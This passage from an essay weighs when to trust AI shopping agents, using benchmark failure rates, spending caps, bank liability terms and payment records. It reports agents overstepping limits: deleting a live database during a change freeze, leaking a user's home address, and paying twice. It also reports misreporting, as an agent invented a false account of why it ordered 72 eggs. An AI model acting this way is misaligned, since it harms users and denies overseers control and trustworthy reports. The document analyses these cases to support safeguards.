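The same arithmetic can help a user choose between models. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling receipts with a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra came first, completing 62.5% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4%. An attempt cost $1.01 with Astra and $0.17 with Sol, according to *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the test. Astra therefore costs 84 cents more per attempt and fails 1.1 percentage points less often. If that small difference in failure rate is real, Astra is worth the extra money only when a failure costs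 more than about $76 (0.84 / 0.011).

A published failure rate is rarely the right value for p, because it depends on what the test counts as a failure. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a dinner-planning task in which 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant. Only 152 passed, mostly because the others did not name the files that supported the choice. The error rate is therefore about 2% for someone who just wants a place to eat and about 71% for someone who has to justify the choice to colleagues.

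### Cheap tasks as evidence about expensive ones

A parent might let an agent buy groceries for a few months before trusting it with a bicycle. If 50 purchases in a row go well, the agent's error rate could still be almost 6%, since an agent with that rate would get through 50 purchases without a mistake about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the parent would need about 90 successes in a row to show that the rate is below the 3.3% needed in the example. If a mistake cost $3,000 instead of $300, they would need about 900.

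Even those numbers hold only if the agent is as reliable with expensive purchases as with cheap ones. It may not be, because a dishonest seller has more to gain from a $900 electric bicycle than from a bag of rice, and the buyer usually has more requirements for the bicycle. The experiments with gambles showed that models become more cautious as sums grow, so an agent that buys groceries sensibly might pass up a good bicycle.

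The agent may also change during the trial. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI released two new models and began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. A user who was happy with a Dot's purchases in October was partly judging a different system from the one in use after those changes.

ShellBench provides some evidence on how well an agent's past success predicts its future success. GPT-6 Astra completed 48.8% of the tasks on all three attempts and 75.1% at least once. If every attempt at every task had had a 62.5% chance of success, those figures would have been about 24% and 95%. The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. An agent that has done a task well will probably do the same task well again, but its success is weaker evidence about a different task. Rerunning a failed task is also a poor remedy, because the same task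 is likely to fail again. Koc cautions that some of the variation between attempts may come from the AI judge that graded them.

A user can test an agent's judgement about large purchases with little risk by having it choose expensive items without buying them. If the user would have been happy with the bicycle, sofa and washing machine it chose, that is better evidence about the next large purchase than a hundred correct grocery orders.

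### Mistakes nobody notices or can undo

An unnoticed error makes the agent look more reliable than it is, so the user underestimates p. Its cost can also grow over time. If an agent signs up for an unwanted $15-a-month subscription, the user loses $15 if they notice in the first month and $180 if they notice after a year.

Agents make such errors quite often when they have the opportunity. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents wallets to buy financial data with. All 12 set-ups passed a task that required them to value a company. But when a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. A client who read only the valuation would have no reason to suspect this, because paying twice for a company's accounts doesn't change the figures in them.

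In ShellBench, agents also broke a safety requirement in 2,589 of 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about 10%, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). 張 reports that in one set of tasks, agents recommended duplicate or wrong invoice payments 40.3% of the time. The designers put traps in most of the tasks, so the rate for ordinary invoices is probably much lower, though fraudsters do send invoices with similar traps.

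Other mistakes are obvious but permanent. The agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* paid through x402, a system for small automatic payments, and correcting the final answer does not refund a completed payment. Leaked information is even harder to recover. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports that one man said Muse gave his home address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his door. An agent selling a family's old bicycle could easily do the same.

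For losses that large or permanent, an average is a poor guide. A 0.1% chance of losing $20,000 lowers the average gain by only $20, but a family with $20,000 in savings would have nothing left if the loss happened. Making such a loss impossible is safer than estimating its probability. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a guide from November 2026, recommends giving the agent read-only access to existing accounts and a separate account with a limited balance for its purchases. If that account holds $150, the family can't lose more than $150 on a bad purchase. The limit doesn't prevent injury from a bicycle with bad brakes, because that harm doesn't depend on the price.

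### A remedy for each kind of failure

Earlier tests found several reasons why agents choose badly, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prices are out of date | Give it recent comparable listings | The share of estimates within 20% rose from 17% to 49% for a small model |
| The buyer has needs they did not mention | Have the agent ask before buying | Mostly indirect: agents in Visa's test had to ask, and 57% of purchases succeeded |
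| The agent misjudges its own costs | Forecast from logs of similar jobs | Error was 28% lower than the best rival method's during the work, but 2% higher before it |
| The agent weighs errors wrongly | State how bad each error is | GPT and DeepSeek models largely followed the stated ratios when they could reason; two Claude models moved too little |
| The agent buys something it should not | Spending caps and approval | Very little on how many errors they stop |

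The evidence is strongest for giving a model live prices, because the same model made estimates for the same goods with and without them. Nobody has run a similar comparison to test whether agents should ask shoppers questions, for example by giving the same agent the same errands and requiring it to ask three questions on half of them. Asking would plausibly help, since the owner of two identical snowboards could have answered the relevant question in a few seconds.

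These remedies all help an agent make better decisions, while spending caps and approval requirements limit the damage from a bad decision, whatever caused it. Caps and approval are therefore the natural choice when an agent keeps a habit despite instructions, such as favouring the first listing on a page.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, shows what a spending cap can involve. Before each payment, a program runs eight checks in a fixed order, including the size of the payment, the time of day, whether the payee is on an approved list, and the totals for the day, week and month. The program also reserves the money as soon as it approves a request. Without that step, an agent with $100 left could make two $80 requests at the same moment, and both would pass.

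In this design, when an agent has several sets of limits, a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. A generous set that the owner created for a holiday and forgot to delete would therefore override a stricter everyday one. A cap on the amount also wouldn't stop an agent from paying twice for something cheap. To prevent this, a program has to compare each request with the payments already made.

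Software also has to enforce the cap, because an agent may disobey an instruction. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, although it had acknowledged the order to leave the database alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no software enforced the freeze. The paper is about provable spending limits for agents, and its own limit had a defect, although everything an operator could have inspected looked correct. The researchers found the defect only after they had proved their results, and concluded that they should have asked which test would fail if someone removed the enforcement. Someone who sets a $150 limit can test it by trying a $151 payment and checking that the system refuses it.

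A spending limit can go out of date during a task. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then halves the limit during several days of negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The paper suggests requiring confirmation just before the deal and allowing a cooling-off period after it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that pauses an irreversible $45,000 order because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold, and sends it to a manager. These worked examples show how the controls should operate but don't measure how well they work. A threshold for single orders also needs a limit on total spending, or an agent could place five $9,000 orders without approval.

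The simulated store described earlier is closer to a test of checking before payment. Predicting the result of each purchase raised GPT-4o's success rate there by about five percentage points, which is useful but leaves most of the failures in place.

### Seventy-two eggs

OpenAI relies on human approval as the check for its wallet, but this check can fail. In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith gave an AI agent a photograph of his shopping list, and it put four cartons of 18 eggs in his online cart. Smith checked out the cart, and 72 eggs arrived at his house.

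Smith asked the agent why. It replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Landymore, citing Smith's screenshot, reports that the list had no line for eggs. The agent then conceded that it had added them for no reason.

Better price data would not have helped here, nor would asking what Smith wanted, since that was already on the list. A spending cap would probably not have blocked the eggs, because they are cheap. Smith's review of the cart should have worked, but people use an agent to avoid reading through a list of groceries. In the delegation formula, c depends on how carefully a person reads, and it may well fall as the agent improves and the person gets used to approving.

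A program could have done this check more reliably by matching each item in the cart to a line on the list and asking Smith only about any that didn't match. He would then have had to answer one question, about eggs, which would have taken a few seconds. The same approach would suit the bicycle errand. If the approval screen lists the wheel size, the agreed price and the state of the brakes next to what the parent asked for, a 16-inch wheel will be easy to notice.

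Smith also couldn't learn much from the agent's explanation. The agent cited a misreading only after he asked, and it dropped that explanation as soon as he objected. A log of the agent's steps, written as it filled the cart, would have been better evidence.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The value of C for a user depends on whether someone else covers the loss. An agent can't cover it, because existing US law does not hold software legally responsible (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). The loss must therefore be covered by the user, the bank, the seller or the company that provides the agent.

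Banks have been making customers bear the losses that agents cause. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that from November 24, 2026, the bank's terms treat anything an agent does with an account as "initiated and authorized directly by you", and estimates that the change covers some 70 million customers. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) reports that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms in a short time while building their own AI assistants. Kiplinger explains the banks' position by comparing an agent to someone the customer has given a credit card. The customer authorised that person to buy, so the bank holds the customer responsible even for a wrong purchase.

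Kiplinger also names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's wrong purchases. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, but a user who has reviewed the items and given a fingerprint may struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

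On the same panel, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good economic argument for this, because a provider can fix a fault once for millions of users, while each user can do little except check the software's work more. If providers don't pay for mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them, and some of their incentives work against preventing them. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it would earn nothing from a purchase that Muse advised against. The argument is weaker when the agent followed a vague instruction. If a parent asks for "a nice bicycle" and gets the wrong size, it isn't clear that anyone is at fault.

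### What payment records can prove

Deciding who should pay requires knowing whether the agent exceeded its instructions. In an essay that Fortune republished from The Conversation, the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the AI provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's record shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

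An agent can buy something after the user has told it not to, because permission to use an account is separate from permission to do a task. When a user links an agent to a shop, the shop's software issues an access token, which may stay valid for weeks. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that the shop accepts the order because the token is valid, and that the AI provider has the instruction "do not buy" but the shop does not.

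Google's Agent Payments Protocol fills part of this gap. It creates records that can show what information each party received if someone later disputes a purchase. Such records can help establish that a shop displayed a price of $28 or that a user saw a particular cart. They don't by themselves establish that the purchase was within the limits of the task. Luitel lists five things that this would take:

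- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task;
- limits written for that task, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase";
- a link between the records of all the companies involved;
- a check against the limits before each action;
- records that reveal any later changes.

The user would also see the limits and approve them before the agent starts, in case the system mistranslated the request. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions. It would also direct a federal agency to find or develop standards for verifying what users have authorised. It would not expressly require one chain of evidence across different companies.

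In the case of Smith's eggs, a perfect payment record would mostly have helped the shop, because it would have shown that he checked out the cart himself. A record that also included his list would have shown that nobody had asked for eggs. But no payment record can show whether a purchase was good. If an agent with a $100 limit pays $90 for a bicycle that is worth $50 to the family, the records will show nothing wrong.

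### Whether a good record is enough

The delegation formula contains two probabilities and some sums of money, but nothing about what happens inside the agent. On one view, a buyer can therefore ignore whether the agent has a world model. A car insurer sets a premium from accident records without a theory of how the driver's brain represents the road, and a parent could judge a shopping agent by its record in the same way. OpenAI does something similar with LifeVal, which measures how well agents do everyday tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

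The opposing view is that an error rate describes only the situations where it was measured, so only a world model gives grounds for trust in a new one. A customer would have trusted the taxi network trained on shortest paths, because its record was almost perfect until it faced random detours. Or suppose a seller asks the parent's agent for a deposit by bank transfer before anyone has seen the bicycle. An agent that relies on resemblance to earlier purchases may notice only a friendly message and a fair price, while one that can predict what a stranger might do once he has the money has a reason to refuse, even if it has never seen such a request.

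Supporters of measurement can answer that testing with detours is also a form of measurement. A buyer could likewise ask for shopping agents to be tested, before they go on sale, with dishonest sellers and sudden price changes. The theorem about capable agents narrows the disagreement further, since it implies that an agent reliable across a very broad range of tasks would also have a world model.

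The world-model view is right that a good record may not extend to situations no test has covered. But it offers a buyer little to use instead, because nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and establish that its representation of the used bicycle market includes deposits. Even a good map doesn't guarantee reliable performance, since the taxi network trained on random walks had one and still lost track of its position.

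A parent can reasonably trust an agent to buy groceries if it has a long record of buying similar things, even without knowing what the agent represents internally. The parent has no such record the first time the agent buys a bicycle from an unknown seller. They can still let it find the bicycle and agree on a price, but withhold payment until someone has tested the brakes.
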